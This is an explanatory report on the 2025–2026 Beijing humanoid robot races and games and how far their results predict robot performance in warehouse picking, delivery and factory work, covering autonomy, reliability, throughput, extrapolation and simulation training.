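# What robot races say about robot work: forecasting warehouse picking, last-mile delivery and factory tasks

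## From a race result to a day's work: the inference and its terms

In 2026 humanoid robots, which have roughly human-shaped bodies, beat the human world records for the half marathon and the 100 metres, according to the Associated Press articles *Humanoid robot runs faster than any person ever has* (2026) and *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026). That June, BMW vice president Ulrich Wieland showed reporters a humanoid moving car parts at the company's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and said such robots are "still slower than humans", according to The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026).

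The running events are benchmark races, meaning contests on a fixed course with published rules, scored by time, distance or completion. They produce results that anyone can compare from one year to the next, which robotics usually lacks. The winning 100-metre time fell by more than half between the 2025 and 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. Inferring similar progress in paid physical work, such as picking goods from warehouse shelves, carrying parcels to a customer's door or loading machines in a factory, can go wrong at several points. Jonathan Hurst, a professor of robotics at Oregon State University, told the Associated Press that the place to look for progress is "in warehouses and factories where humanoids do work autonomously for hours".

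### Four links

For a race time to predict a day's paid work, four things have to hold:

1. Measurement: the score measures a capability of the robot.
2. Carry-over: the work task needs that capability, and the robot keeps it away from the course.
3. Performance: the robot does the task reliably and fast enough.
4. Adoption: someone finds the robot worth buying and installing.

Wang Chuang, an executive at the Chinese humanoid maker AgiBot, said in Yicai's *Androids Will Run Faster Than Usain Bolt Next Year, Expert Says* that improvement can be rapid once manufacturers optimise for a single scenario such as running. Faster times are then good evidence about running on that track and weak evidence about anything else. A race time also leaves out what happens after the finish line. Several of the 2026 sprinters, including the champion, crashed into a padded barrier just beyond it, and staff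 carried almost all the runners away on stretchers. Just over 40% of the events at the Games required full autonomy, according to Huawei, a technology partner whose figure the Australian broadcaster SBS reported, so a person with a controller may have contributed to some of the other results.

A race result may not carry over to a job that requires something the race didn't test. Sterling Anderson, chief product officer at General Motors, accepts that hands are very useful in a car factory but told reporters "it's not clear that legs are". Even a robot that already does the right kind of work can fail, because a machine that has learned to handle one material may struggle with another. Chinese garment-robot developers describe this problem in Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). Roboticists use the word "transfer" when a robot maintains its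 performance on objects, places or tasks that were not in its training.

A robot can have the right capability and still do the job too badly or too slowly. Aitu, a Chinese maker of sewing automation, reports that its robots separate pieces of fabric correctly 97% of the time, for one product category and one type of cloth. But in Qianjiang Evening News' *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成，但老板们已经坐不住了* (2026), Aitu's chief executive says the humanoid is only 20–30% as efficient as a worker.

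Adoption depends on what else the buyer could do with the money. Ben Armstrong, who directs the Industrial Performance Center at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls humanoids "a million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem" because simpler machines can often sort parts. *China builds 85% of the world’s humanoids robots for cheap at scale* (Chan, 2026) reports that Chinese factories build humanoids cheaply and in quantity but have trouble finding buyers. A slow robot can still sell, however. Aitu estimates that its robot, at its present efficiency, would pay for itself in about 18 months in an industry that cannot recruit enough people. That is a seller's estimate, but it shows why speed and commercial value need separate forecasts.

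If this chain breaks, robots may still do the work by some other route. Amazon's stowing robot, which places goods on densely packed fabric shelves, has no legs, so a forecaster who watched only the races would have missed it. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) reports that the robot had performed more than 500,000 stows in a working warehouse.

### Movement, control and setting

Locomotion is moving the robot's own body, by walking, running, jumping or balancing. Navigation is finding and following a route while avoiding obstacles, and manipulation is handling objects, such as by grasping, moving or inserting them. The BMW robot needed all three in a short demonstration in which it stepped away from a charging station, went to a stack of boxes, took out a part and placed it in a trolley. Amazon divides these abilities between machines. Small mobile robots bring shelves to a station,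 where a fixed arm handles the items. A wheeled pavement robot on a delivery round needs locomotion and navigation but not manipulation, because the customer lifts out the food. A sprint tests locomotion, and some navigation if nobody is steering, but not manipulation.

Who controls a machine matters as much as which machine it is. ISO (2025), a draft revision of the International Organization for Standardization's robotics vocabulary, defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks from current state and sensing, "without human intervention". The standard in force, ISO (2021), uses the same wording. The draft defines teleoperation as real-time control of a robot's motion by a person at a remote site. Both documents class a teleoperated manipulator as a "robotic device" rather than a robot. A semi-autonomous mode falls between autonomy and teleoperation, with a program and a person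 sharing control.

Real machines can switch between these categories. Amazon's Vulcan, a warehouse arm that picks and stows, works alone until it meets an item it cannot handle, then calls for a person. A delivery robot that gets stuck in the road and waits for a remote operator to drive it clear has been autonomous for most of the trip and teleoperated for the rest. A factory welding arm may run thousands of cycles without human intervention, but it only repeats a script. *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research group Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), leaves such arms out of its count of autonomous robots because autonomy requires the machine to perceive and decide. The distinction affects costs, since a buyer saves no labour if each robot needs its own remote operator.

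A structured environment is one whose layout, objects and events the operators know in advance or arrange to suit the robot. A running track is close to fully structured. Most workplaces are structured in some respects but not others, and it helps to identify which. At Amazon's stowing stations, floor markers guide the mobile robots, and a person screens out liquids and damaged goods before items reach the arm. But the contents of the bins are jumbled, and the building may hold more than a million different products. A garment factory has fixed tables and machines, but the cloth changes shape as soon as a gripper closes on it. Delivery companies can't control the pedestrians and traffic around pavements, but they add a little structure by keeping their robots inside small zones.

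### Epoch AI's five stages

A claim that a robot "can" do a job may refer to a laboratory clip or a commercial service. Rivière and Denain distinguish the two with a five-stage scale, which they applied in February 2026 to tasks in industry, homes and navigation.

| Stage | What it means | A task they placed there |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task; core capabilities remain unproven even in controlled settings | Assembling IKEA furniture |
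| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC case |
| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the required capabilities in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work, within a limited area or scope | Delivering restaurant food |
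| Production deployment | Robots work commercially, with proven economic value, and meet the field's safety and quality thresholds | Picking items of varying fragility and weight |

The scale rates the best robot for each task, whatever its shape. Warehouse picking reached the top because of purpose-built machines, so a humanoid's progress on the track does not affect that rating. The upper stages also have conditions that a robot cannot meet just by getting faster. In the hour-long demonstration on which Rivière and Denain based their package-sorting rating, a robot made by Figure, a Californian humanoid company, was about four times slower than an average worker. By May 2026 a Figure robot was averaging 2.83 seconds a package against a human intern's 2.79 in a ten-hour contest, according to ProPakistani's *Human intern beats humanoid robot at its own game* (2026). But Figure livestreamed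 its robots sorting around the clock at its own headquarters, according to Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*. Read literally, the scale still classes such a demonstration as "validated in lab" until the robots do the job at a working site.

### Success, interventions and throughput

The success rate, *p*, is the share of attempts that end correctly without human help. If a robot makes *r* attempts an hour, its failures per hour are

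*r* × (1 − *p*).

Roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed put reliability in warehouse deployments at over 99%, possibly 99.9%. At 600 picks an hour, a 99% success rate means one failure every 10 minutes, and 99.9% means one every 100 minutes.

High success rates are also hard to establish from short trials. The Chinese company PIABOT says that one of its robots completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours at an electronics manufacturer without an error. When *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Here that is 0.13%, so a robot that averages three failures a shift could have produced this result.

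Some failures delay the work only briefly. The Amazon system includes a device that turns each item to the right angle before the arm takes it, and its designers accepted a 98% success rate there because the device can try again. If the second try is independent of the first, the device succeeds within two tries 99.96% of the time. Other failures stop the work until a person comes. The intervention rate counts these per hour or per thousand operations. *Habilis-β* (2026), a paper from the company Tommoro Robotics, uses the inverse, the mean time between interventions, which is running time divided by the number of interventions. In a one-hour run of a real logistics task, its robot completed 124 tasks with a success rate of 82.7%, which implies about 150 attempts and 26 failures. The mean time between interventions was 137.4 seconds, or about 26 interventions an hour. The two counts agree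 because the testers stepped in whenever a cycle ran past its time limit.

Throughput is the number of correctly completed units per hour, and it is easy to overstate. A conveyor that presents an item every six seconds gives a robot 600 opportunities an hour. *LIBERO-Industry* (2026), a benchmark for factory handling, warns against reading that figure as output and computes throughput from the successful products alone:

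throughput = 3600 × (successful units) / (observed seconds).

*SuperSuit* (2026) gets an equivalent figure by dividing the success rate by the average cycle time, including resets and recovery. Recovery time makes a real difference even when failures are rare. If a robot picks every six seconds and stands idle for two minutes after each failure while someone clears it, a 99% success rate stretches the average cycle from 6 to 7.2 seconds and gives 495 good picks an hour. At 99.9%, the robot makes 588. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) points out that timing only finished jobs causes a subtler error, because it makes a robot that finishes the easy jobs and abandons the hard ones look fast.

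Tasks with several steps are even harder to complete reliably. A robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes a ten-step task with probability 0.95¹⁰, about 60%, if failures at different steps are independent. To complete the whole task 99% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99.9% at every step. Real failures are not independent, however, and the completion rate can be higher or lower than this calculation suggests. If the same few awkward objects cause the failures at every step, it could be as high as 95%. It is lower if errors accumulate. The Tommoro researchers found that models with a high success rate on single trials could deteriorate rapidly under repetition, as small errors left each new cycle with a worse starting position. If success fell by one percentage point per step, from 95% at the first to 86% at the tenth, the robot would complete only 37%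 of its ten-step tasks. A laboratory score from single trials, with a person tidying the table between them, doesn't show which of these cases applies.

### Do long hours make up for slowness?

Rivière and Denain report that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, and argue that speed is not the main bottleneck because a robot can work 20 hours a day. A robot's daily output in human hours is its working hours multiplied by its speed relative to a person. To match one 8-hour human shift in 20 hours, a robot must work at 40% of a person's speed. Robots in the reported range are slower than that, and would produce between 2 and 6.7 human hours of work a day.

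So the claim holds for the best machines but not as a general rule for workplaces, at least when comparing one robot with one worker. *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans* (Ngo, 2026) reports that UBTech, a large Chinese humanoid maker, puts its Walker S2 at 30–50% of human productivity on specific tasks. Over a 20-hour day, that equals 6 to 10 hours of human work. Vulcan comes out well ahead because it works at close to human speed on each operation.

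The 20 hours also need checking, because batteries run down. Figure's robots sorted more than 28,000 packages in 24 hours, according to TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*, but they worked in turns. At the average pace in the May contest, the intern would have sorted about 12,900 packages in ten hours. Each robot sorted roughly 14,000 packages, slightly more than the intern, if two shared the position during the 24-hour run, or about 9,300 if three did. Long hours may also require people on duty. Amazon designed its stowing system to run more than 20 hours a day, and one person feeds every three robotic cells.

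A slow robot can still be a good purchase if it is cheap, because a warehouse with a backlog can run two of them overnight. This doesn't work when tasks have to be done at a particular time. On an assembly line that advances every 18 seconds, a robot that needs 40 seconds will miss its part however many hours it runs. Similarly, a delivery robot gains little from being available at four in the morning, when few people order food.

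## Robot races and games: what the results measure

Beijing has hosted two half marathons for humanoid robots, in April 2025 and April 2026, and two World Humanoid Robot Games, each in August. Most of the evidence that robots can now outrun people comes from these four events. The rules matter as much as the times, because people steered some of the robots, changed their batteries or picked them up when they fell.

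### The half marathons

Only 6 of the 21 entrants finished in 2025, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026). Many of the robots fell repeatedly, lost their heads or spun out of control. Tiangong Ultra, from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, won in 2:40:42, an average of 7.9 km/h, which is a slow jog. In 2026 Lightning, from the Chinese smartphone maker Honor, won in 50:26, an average of 25 km/h, beating the human world record of 57:20.

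*Humanoid robot wins half marathon* (Tao, Chen and Niu, 2026) reports that 102 teams entered the 2026 race. Of these, 47 finished, 18 with robots that navigated autonomously and 29 with robots steered by remote control. The completion rate rose from 29% to 46%, but this is weaker evidence of progress than the winning time, because the earlier race had only 21 entrants. If the chance of finishing had not changed, a gap this large would still occur about one time in seven.

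A remote-controlled Lightning ran the fastest time of 2026, 48:19, but did not win because the organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, as Qianlong's *Who is Winner?* (2026) explains. Its adjusted time of 57:59 put it behind three autonomous Lightnings. A remote-controlled robot would have had to finish in about 42 minutes to win. The organisers chose the factor to favour autonomy, so anyone following these races over several years should record the unweighted time and the type of control separately.

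The two Lightnings also give a rough idea of how much time autonomy adds. The autonomous champion took 4% longer than the remote-controlled robot of the same model. Autonomous robots seem to have finished about as often as the others. They made up 38% of the finishers and about 40% of the field, according to the organisers' figure for the field in Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). The robots had their own lane, separate from the human runners, so navigation mostly meant staying on the road, though the course included slopes, bends and narrow sections.

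People helped the robots in other ways. A judge in a golf cart followed each robot and recorded rule violations, battery swaps and penalty times, and the course had aid stations. The organisers released one robot every 30 seconds so that the start wasn't crowded. On the last stretch the champion hit a barricade and fell, and people helped it up, which in a warehouse would count as one intervention in 50 minutes.

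### The Games, one year apart

The World Humanoid Robot Games grew from 280 teams and 26 events in 2025 to 666 teams and 51 events in 2026. Global Times' *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026) gives the best results from both years. The table also includes the half marathon, and the human records come mainly from the Beijing newspaper 新京报's *机器人中短跑一年内全面超越人类* (2026).

| Event | 2025 | 2026 | Change | Men's world record |
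|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 2.5 times as fast | 9.58 s |
| 400 m | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s | 2.3 times as fast | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 m | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 | 2.8 times as fast | 3:26.00 |
| Half marathon | 2:40:42 | 50:26 | 3.2 times as fast | 57:20 |
| Standing high jump | 0.96 m | 3.40 m | 3.5 times as high | 2.45 m, with a run-up |
| Standing long jump | 1.25 m | 4.83 m | 3.9 times as far | – |

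The 100 m and 400 m rows are for the larger size class. A robot also jumped 7.97 metres in a long jump event that was new in 2026. The state broadcaster CCTV compared that distance with the 1.25 metres of 2025 (央视新闻, *人形机器人运动会到底比什么？*, 2026). This makes the gain look much larger than it was, because the 2025 distance came from a different event.

Several robots achieved results like these. The first six robots in the 1,500 metres all beat the human record. In the 400-metre final, the four finishers ran between 38.15 and 40.08 seconds, according to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026). But three of those four teams had entered the same robot, Honor's Lightning, and the fourth had entered a Tiangong Ultra, so the final shows only that two designs are fast.

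The flat races required autonomy, and 新京报's *机器人如何完成一场自主奔跑？* (2026) describes how it worked. In 2025 most of the autonomous robots used a camera to follow the white lane lines, and they often strayed. For 2026 the teams built a three-dimensional map of the arena before the races. Each robot used a sensor on its head to locate itself on the map to within centimetres, and followed a planned path along its lane. An operator still gave the command to run after hearing the starting gun. At the finish, referees told operators by intercom when to stop their robots remotely.

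The robot steered itself only between the start and the finish, with a complete map and no obstacles. Warehouse operators can also map their buildings, so the method should transfer better to fixed indoor routes than to a pavement full of pedestrians.

### Where the speed came from

A robot's running speed is its step length multiplied by its steps per second. Honor's engineers modelled Lightning on elite human athletes and gave it legs about 95 cm long, which help lengthen its steps. Swinging long legs quickly takes a lot of torque (turning force) at the joints. Han Gang, a motion-control specialist at the centre that built Tiangong Ultra, said in People's Daily's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) that his team used joints with 300 newton-metres of torque in 2025 and that the industry has since widely adopted stronger ones. He also credited lighter materials and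 batteries that release energy faster.

An electric motor's torque rises roughly in proportion to the current, but the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current, so doubling a joint's torque produces about four times the heat. A motor can absorb some of this heat during a sprint, but the robot has to get rid of it during a half marathon. Honor cools Lightning's joints throughout the race with a liquid-cooling system it adapted from consumer electronics such as smartphones.

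Heat also affected running style. A smaller robot, Tiangong Omni, won its 400-metre final with its hands held up near its face. Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026) reports that the engineers started with a human arm swing and trained the robot in simulation, with a reward for better running. Over many repetitions, the training produced the raised-hands posture instead. Fast arm swings overload the shoulder joints, which then heat up and use more energy, and the robot could not have sustained them for 400 metres. Han said the hip joints are the ones to watch in longer races.

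It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from better hardware and how much from better control. Han told People's Daily that hardware in many ways determines a robot's athletic performance. But *赛场照见人形机器人新跨越* (孙 and 华, 2026) reports that he attributed the improvement essentially to motion-control models and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produced Omni's posture. Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University, thinks the half marathon reflects Chinese hardware manufacturing more than any significant scientific advance.

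Running the 2026 control software on a 2025 robot would help to show how much of the improvement came from software and how much from hardware. The table tennis event at the Games also held the hardware fixed. *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports that all 12 teams used the same 1.73-metre robot, and differences between them therefore came mostly from software. The distinction matters for work because longer legs are of little use in a factory, whereas better ways of training a robot in simulation might also help it use its arms.

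Some of the speed also came from preparing for particular events. Guo Yijie, who led development of Tiangong Ultra, said his team tuned it for acceleration in the 100 metres and for bends in the longer races. A month before the Games, Omni was still far slower than its winning pace. The team then improved its power and cooling and made it lighter.

### Obstacles, a relay and a barbell

The robots performed much worse when the organisers added obstacles. The 400-metre obstacle race, new in 2026, had 16 of them, including high platforms, tyres, a crawling tunnel and stepping posts. Operators steered every robot in the final by remote control, according to 央视新闻 (CCTV News), *视频丨从“会走”到“能爬” 机器人400米障碍赛24日完赛* (2026). Tiangong Omni won in 4:11.44, a day after it had run the flat 400 metres in 45.66 seconds. Its obstacle time was five and a half times its flat time, even with a person in control.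 Teams could skip any of the last three obstacles after one failed attempt, for a penalty of two and a half minutes each, so the winning time may include penalties.

The robots did worse in the 4 × 100 metre relay. Only one of the 22 teams, Tiangong, completed a valid race and reached the final, which it won in 2:20.79. That is four times as long as four separate sprints at the record pace, which would take about 35 seconds. There was no baton, as 王, 魏 and 张 (2026) explain in *看机器人表演“无实物”接力赛*. Two robots completed an exchange when any part of their bodies overlapped inside a 30-metre zone. A Tiangong team member told Global Times that the track was only 2.1 metres wide and that large robots could easily collide if they followed preset paths at speed.

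The Global Times article with that interview mistakenly gives 4:11.44 as the relay time. That was the winning time in the obstacle race, according to Zhang and Chen, writing in the same newspaper two days after the opening, and 胡 (2026), in *捂脸跑“娇羞机器人”再夺400米障碍赛冠军*. A results caption in 新华网's *2026世界人形机器人运动会赛况* (2026) confirms that the relay time was 2:20.79.

Weightlifting was the whole-body event that depended most on the hands. A robot had to grip a barbell with its fingers, raise it overhead and hold it for two seconds. The winner of the heavyweight class, for robots weighing between 40 and 80 kg, lifted 16 kg, according to 新京报's *第二届世界人形机器人运动会｜机器人赛场炫技 练的都是真本事* (2026). Robots from the winning team's centre had just outrun every human sprinter in history, but a weight that many adults can lift put their hands at risk. An engineer on the team called the strength of the hand under load the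 most fragile part of the system, and the team had to change the training to discourage arm positions that might break the fingers.

### The work-like events

The organisers expanded the work-like events from 6 in 2025 to 21 in 2026, according to 北京青年报's *第二届世界人形机器人运动会｜“天工”机器人为何能屡破赛事纪录* (2026). Teams could use teleoperation in these events, but it counted half as much as full autonomy. Many events involved several jobs in a row over 20 to 30 minutes. A robot that failed one stage got no score for it and could not skip to the next, according to 机器之心's *智元把“上班用”的机器人拉去比赛，拿了双榜第一* (2026), a promotional article about the robot maker AgiBot.

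The assembly-feeding event copied a real process from an engine plant. 中国之声's *向上攀登、向下扎根！这届人形机器人运动会精彩纷呈* (2026) lists its stages:

1. Move four bins of parts from a trolley to shelves at different heights.
2. Pick out boxed, bagged, loose and bundled parts and put each type in its place on a rack.
3. Insert intake and exhaust valves into the matching holes in a cylinder head, with millimetre precision.

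Liang Xuexiu, secretary-general of the Beijing robotics industry association, said that some robots got through all three. Their ability to adjust and carry on after a bad grasp or a part that had moved impressed Liang more than the running did.

Another event gave robots 30 minutes to plug in three electric cars, or to disconnect the charging guns and put them back. That allows ten minutes a car for a job that takes most drivers less than a minute. The limit indicates what the organisers thought was a reasonable challenge in 2026, not how fast the best robot was.

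In the power-tool event, a robot hand from the company LinkerBot drove 18 screws in five minutes without human intervention, or one about every 17 seconds. At that pace it would drive 216 an hour if it could keep going. The task was harder than the count suggests because the robot had to align the screwdriver with the slot in each screw to within 0.1 mm, notice when a screw was crooked, and stop turning when it was tight, as the team explained in 北京日报's *8个机器人“指尖冠军”出炉 灵巧手比拼0.1毫米的精细* (2026). The robot had done less well in the preliminary round because the team hadn't allowed enough for the lighting in the hall.

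There is no world record for driving screws, so 18 in five minutes can't be compared with a human figure as 8.64 seconds can. To make that comparison, a factory manager would have to time workers at the same bench. The manager would also want to know how many attempts failed, but a gold medal only shows that a robot scored higher than its rivals. Other results have the same limitation, such as the 27 seconds that a robot from a joint Wuhan University and AgiBot team took to find a spoon and a salt container and weigh out 20 grams to within half a gram.

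Autonomous teams won four of the eight events for robot hands: power tools, powder weighing, block building and moving beans with tweezers. The winners of the other four events (nailing, opening bottles, unpacking boxes and connecting cables) did not use full autonomy, even though the scoring favoured it. The third-placed team in the tweezers event, whose operator was a second-year university student, moved 33 beans in the preliminary round and 71 in the final a week later. Between rounds, the team reviewed its mistakes, changed how the robot held the tweezers and adjusted the software. Since the score more than doubled without a new robot, it mostly measured the team's familiarity with the event.

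Gong Xiao, a member of the organising committee, said the autonomous robots did better in the preliminary rounds than many people had expected. But they could still go wrong if an object's material, softness or angle changed slightly. The Games only partly tested how well robots cope with such changes, a problem known as transfer. AgiBot says that in the library event its robot had not seen the arrangement of the books beforehand and that the light differed from its training conditions. However, teams knew the general task months ahead and could practise it.

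The work-like events are still much better evidence about work than the sprints, and they will become more useful if the organisers repeat them unchanged. The games had 15 more events than in 2025, and harder tasks, so the work-like events do not yet have a year-on-year series like the one for running. The organisers also released more than 2,500 hours of training and competition data, which other developers can use to train robots for handling tasks.

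### Why two points make no trend

The winning half-marathon time in 2026 was 31% of the winning time in 2025. If the same proportional gain happened again, the winner in 2027 would finish in

50:26 × (50:26 / 2:40:42) ≈ 15 minutes 50 seconds,

which is an average of 80 km/h. The calculation is correct and the forecast is absurd, at least for a two-legged machine on a road with bends and narrow sections.

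Choosing a different rule doesn't solve the problem. The winner's average speed rose by 17.2 km/h between the two races, and adding another 17.2 km/h gives a winning time of about 30 minutes. The winning time fell by 1 hour and 50 minutes, and subtracting that again gives a negative time of almost an hour, which is impossible. A curve that flattens out just below 50 minutes would fit the data as well as any of these. A line can always be drawn exactly through two points, so there is no error by which to judge how good it is.

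The results also come from different robots under different conditions. Tiangong Ultra won in 2025 and Lightning won in 2026, from a field nearly five times as large. A larger field tends to produce a faster winner even if the typical entrant is no better. Most companies had not put much effort into running before the first race, so they could still make easy improvements, which can't be repeated.

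More data from a short period can mislead just as badly. Tiangong Ultra ran the 100 metres in 9.39 seconds on 22 August 2026 and in 8.64 seconds on 26 August, with several times in between. If it kept improving by 8% every four days, its time a year later would be about 0.004 seconds, which is impossible. The differences over those four days reflect tuning and whether the robot got a clean start.

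Autonomous drone racing provides a longer comparison. At the AlphaPilot contest in 2019, a human pilot flew the course about twice as fast as the best autonomous drone. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann et al., 2023) reports that an autonomous drone, Swift, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat leading human pilots at a contest in Abu Dhabi. Autonomous drones went from half the human speed to victory in about six years, but the courses and rules changed, so even these results don't form a single curve. Swift also trained in simulation for one track, with the gate positions known in advance, much as the sprinting humanoids had a map of their arena.

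### Fifty minutes and an eight-hour shift

A fast half marathon is good evidence of several qualities that a working robot needs. The joints withstand thousands of hard impacts, the motors stay cool enough to keep working, the battery system delivers high power for most of an hour, and the robot keeps its balance through bends and slopes. Du Xiaodi, an engineer at Honor, expects the liquid cooling and structural reliability to be useful in industry, which is the most plausible way for racing to benefit factory work. A robot that lifts boxes all day also has hot motors, but the work strains its arms and hands as well as its legs.

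Even the champion ran for only 50 minutes, and more than half of the teams failed to finish. If races were independent, a robot with a 46% chance of finishing each one would finish four in a row only about 4.5% of the time (0.46⁴). The best robots are more reliable than the average entrant, and a race is rougher on a robot than most jobs. Still, a buyer can learn very little from a winning time about how often a robot will break down over a month of shifts.

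To support the robots at the Games, the organisers set up 24 repair bays in the car park under the arena and a charging area for up to 1,200 batteries. The repair bays were almost constantly full from seven in the morning until eleven at night. Two operators could accompany each robot to the competition area. This support is unsurprising for machines running at their limits, but a warehouse would have to pay for the repairs and the staff. AgiBot says it entered only production models, with no bodies built specially for the Games. If so, its results are a better guide to the performance a customer could buy than a record set by a robot tuned for one distance.

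Failures on the field were common too. 第一财经's *百米快过博尔特，难逃“翻车”名场面，机器人离满分还有多远？* (2026) describes robots that collapsed when the starting gun fired and others that made mistakes in the work-like events. Zhao Tongyang, founder of the robot maker EngineAI, gave the industry 60 out of 100 and said the missing 40 points were for fine handling and stable operation over long periods.

The crashes after the 100-metre finish line are a small example of how scoring shapes what a robot learns to do. The clock stops at the line, so stopping safely does not improve a team's result, but a robot carrying parts past other workers would have to do it many times a day. A developer at the Beijing centre said that the robots could brake and stay upright in training, and that the padded wall stood too close to the line for them to slow down, which may well be true.

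## Why running and handling improve at different rates

Developers can train a robot to run almost entirely in simulation, where practice is cheap and falls do no damage. They can't yet reliably train one this way to pick up a bag of crisps, which is much of the reason running has improved faster than warehouse handling.

### Training a runner in simulation

A running robot's movements come from a policy, a program that turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. The policy is usually a neural network, and engineers train it by reinforcement learning. Teams differ in the details, but the usual steps are:

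1. Engineers build a simulated copy of the robot, with the length and mass of each part, the range of each joint and the torque limit of each motor.
2. Thousands of these copies try to run at once. At first the commands are close to random and almost every copy falls over.
3. The software scores each moment of each attempt. A simple score is *a* × (forward speed) − *b* × (tilt of the body) − *c* × (energy used), with a large penalty for falling. The engineers choose the weights *a*, *b* and *c*.
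4. The training algorithm adjusts the network so that commands that led to better scores become more likely, and the copies try again.
5. Between attempts, the engineers vary the friction of the ground, the mass of the body and the strength of the motors, and sometimes give the robot a shove. The simulator's values are never exactly right, so the policy has to work across a range of them.
6. The engineers copy the trained network to the real robot.

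A computer that simulates 4,000 robots at real-time speed produces 4,000 hours of practice every hour, or about five and a half months. Skills learned in simulation can transfer well to real robots. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained a single policy on about 1,000 simulated bodies with two, four or six legs. It then controlled real robots without further training, including some with altered joint limits.

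Running suits this method because most of the physics involves the robot's own body, which the engineers know well, having built it. Brian Machado, chief executive of the robot maker Bracket Bot, told the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) that dancing is simpler than most tasks because "the floor doesn't do anything". The same is true of running on a track. The main unknown outside the robot is how well its feet grip the track, and one slightly cautious gait can work across a wide range of grip.

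A running robot can also often recover from small errors. If a foot lands two centimetres from the intended spot, the policy can correct for it on the next step. A computer can score the attempt without human judgement, since it only has to measure how far the robot went and whether it fell.

Rivière and Denain similarly point out that a robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. A glass is roughly 7 cm wide, so a gripper that is 10 cm off misses it or knocks it over. Running has a smaller margin for error than crossing a room, because a badly placed foot can cause a fall, but the margin is still closer to that of crossing a room than to that of reaching for a glass.

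### One warehouse pick

Suppose a robot has to take a jar of sauce from a bin that also contains a bag of crisps and a loose charging cable, and put the jar in a box.

The robot first has to perceive the jar. The bag may hide part of it from the cameras, and glass reflects light and shows whatever is behind it. The software has to estimate where the jar ends and how it is lying, whereas a running robot with a map of the stadium has no comparable problem.

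Next, the robot chooses a grasp. A gripper with two parallel fingers, the most common kind of robot hand, needs room on both sides of the jar. A suction cup needs only one exposed surface that is smooth enough to seal. In theory, a cup 4 cm across with half an atmosphere of suction can hold about 6 kg, but a wrinkle that lets air in can reduce that to almost nothing. Rodney Brooks observes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that soft shipping packages and suction grippers have developed together, so suction is now the fastest way to grab such packages.

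Contact is where simulation becomes unreliable. Two fingers, each pressing with force *N*, can hold a jar of mass *m* without slipping if

2*μN* ≥ *m*(*g* + *a*),

where *μ* is the friction between finger and glass, *g* is gravity and *a* is the upward acceleration. With *μ* = 0.5, a 500-gram jar at rest needs about 5 newtons from each finger. If condensation halves the friction, it needs about 10. The robot can't see the friction directly, and pressing hard to be safe would crush the crisps if it had to pick up the bag instead.

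Varying the simulated friction helps less with handling than with running. A robot may be able to use one gait on every floor, but it needs different grips for a wet jar and a bag of crisps, so it has to find out which kind of object it is holding.

Ken Goldberg (2025) explains in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* why it is hard to train robots to handle objects in simulation. The edges and surfaces in contact keep changing, materials deform slightly, and friction depends on microscopic details of the surface. These are hard to measure and model, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. A grip learned in a simulation that looks realistic can therefore still fail on a real object.

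Lifting the jar changes the problem again, because the sauce shifts inside it, the bag slides into the gap, and the cable may come up with it. Six numbers can describe a rigid object's position and orientation, but a cable or a cloth can bend anywhere, so no short list of numbers describes its shape, and each tug can change it. Handling also gets harder as the robot moves faster. Generalist, a company that builds robot foundation models, explains that at higher speeds friction behaves differently, camera images blur and the robot has less time to react. A running robot also has less time to react at higher speeds, but it doesn't have to keep hold of an object.

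Finally, the robot places the jar. Dropping it into a large box takes little precision, but a divided carton might leave a few millimetres of clearance on each side, and there is less clearance when inserting an engine valve. The software also has to check that the jar is intact and that no second item went into the box. A simulator can check this automatically, but only if it models breakage and tangling correctly.

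Most of these steps were easy at the pharmacy warehouse in China that Understanding AI's reporter visited in May 2026. A Galbot robot moved boxes from a shelf to a chute and didn't have to handle bags or cables. It still took around 40 seconds per item, although Galbot said newer installations were twice as fast. Each new product also required about five minutes of training.

### The data gap

If simulation can't supply the practice, robots have to get it in the real world. Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, compared the amount of robot data with the text and images used to train a large language model. A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view that training material, while the largest robot dataset reported by August 2025 held about one year of data. Goldberg wrote that at that rate, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data would arrive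 in 100,000 years.

Robot data usually comes from recording a robot's cameras and joints while a person controls it remotely. An hour of operation yields at most an hour of data, whereas simulation can generate many hours of data in the same time. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but Goldberg doubts that software will soon be able to recover precise finger movements from two-dimensional images.

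Goldberg prefers to put robots to work using conventional engineering alongside machine learning, then train on the data they record. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. That is far more than the one-year dataset, but it covers only package sorting. Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and disagrees with the optimists mainly about when.

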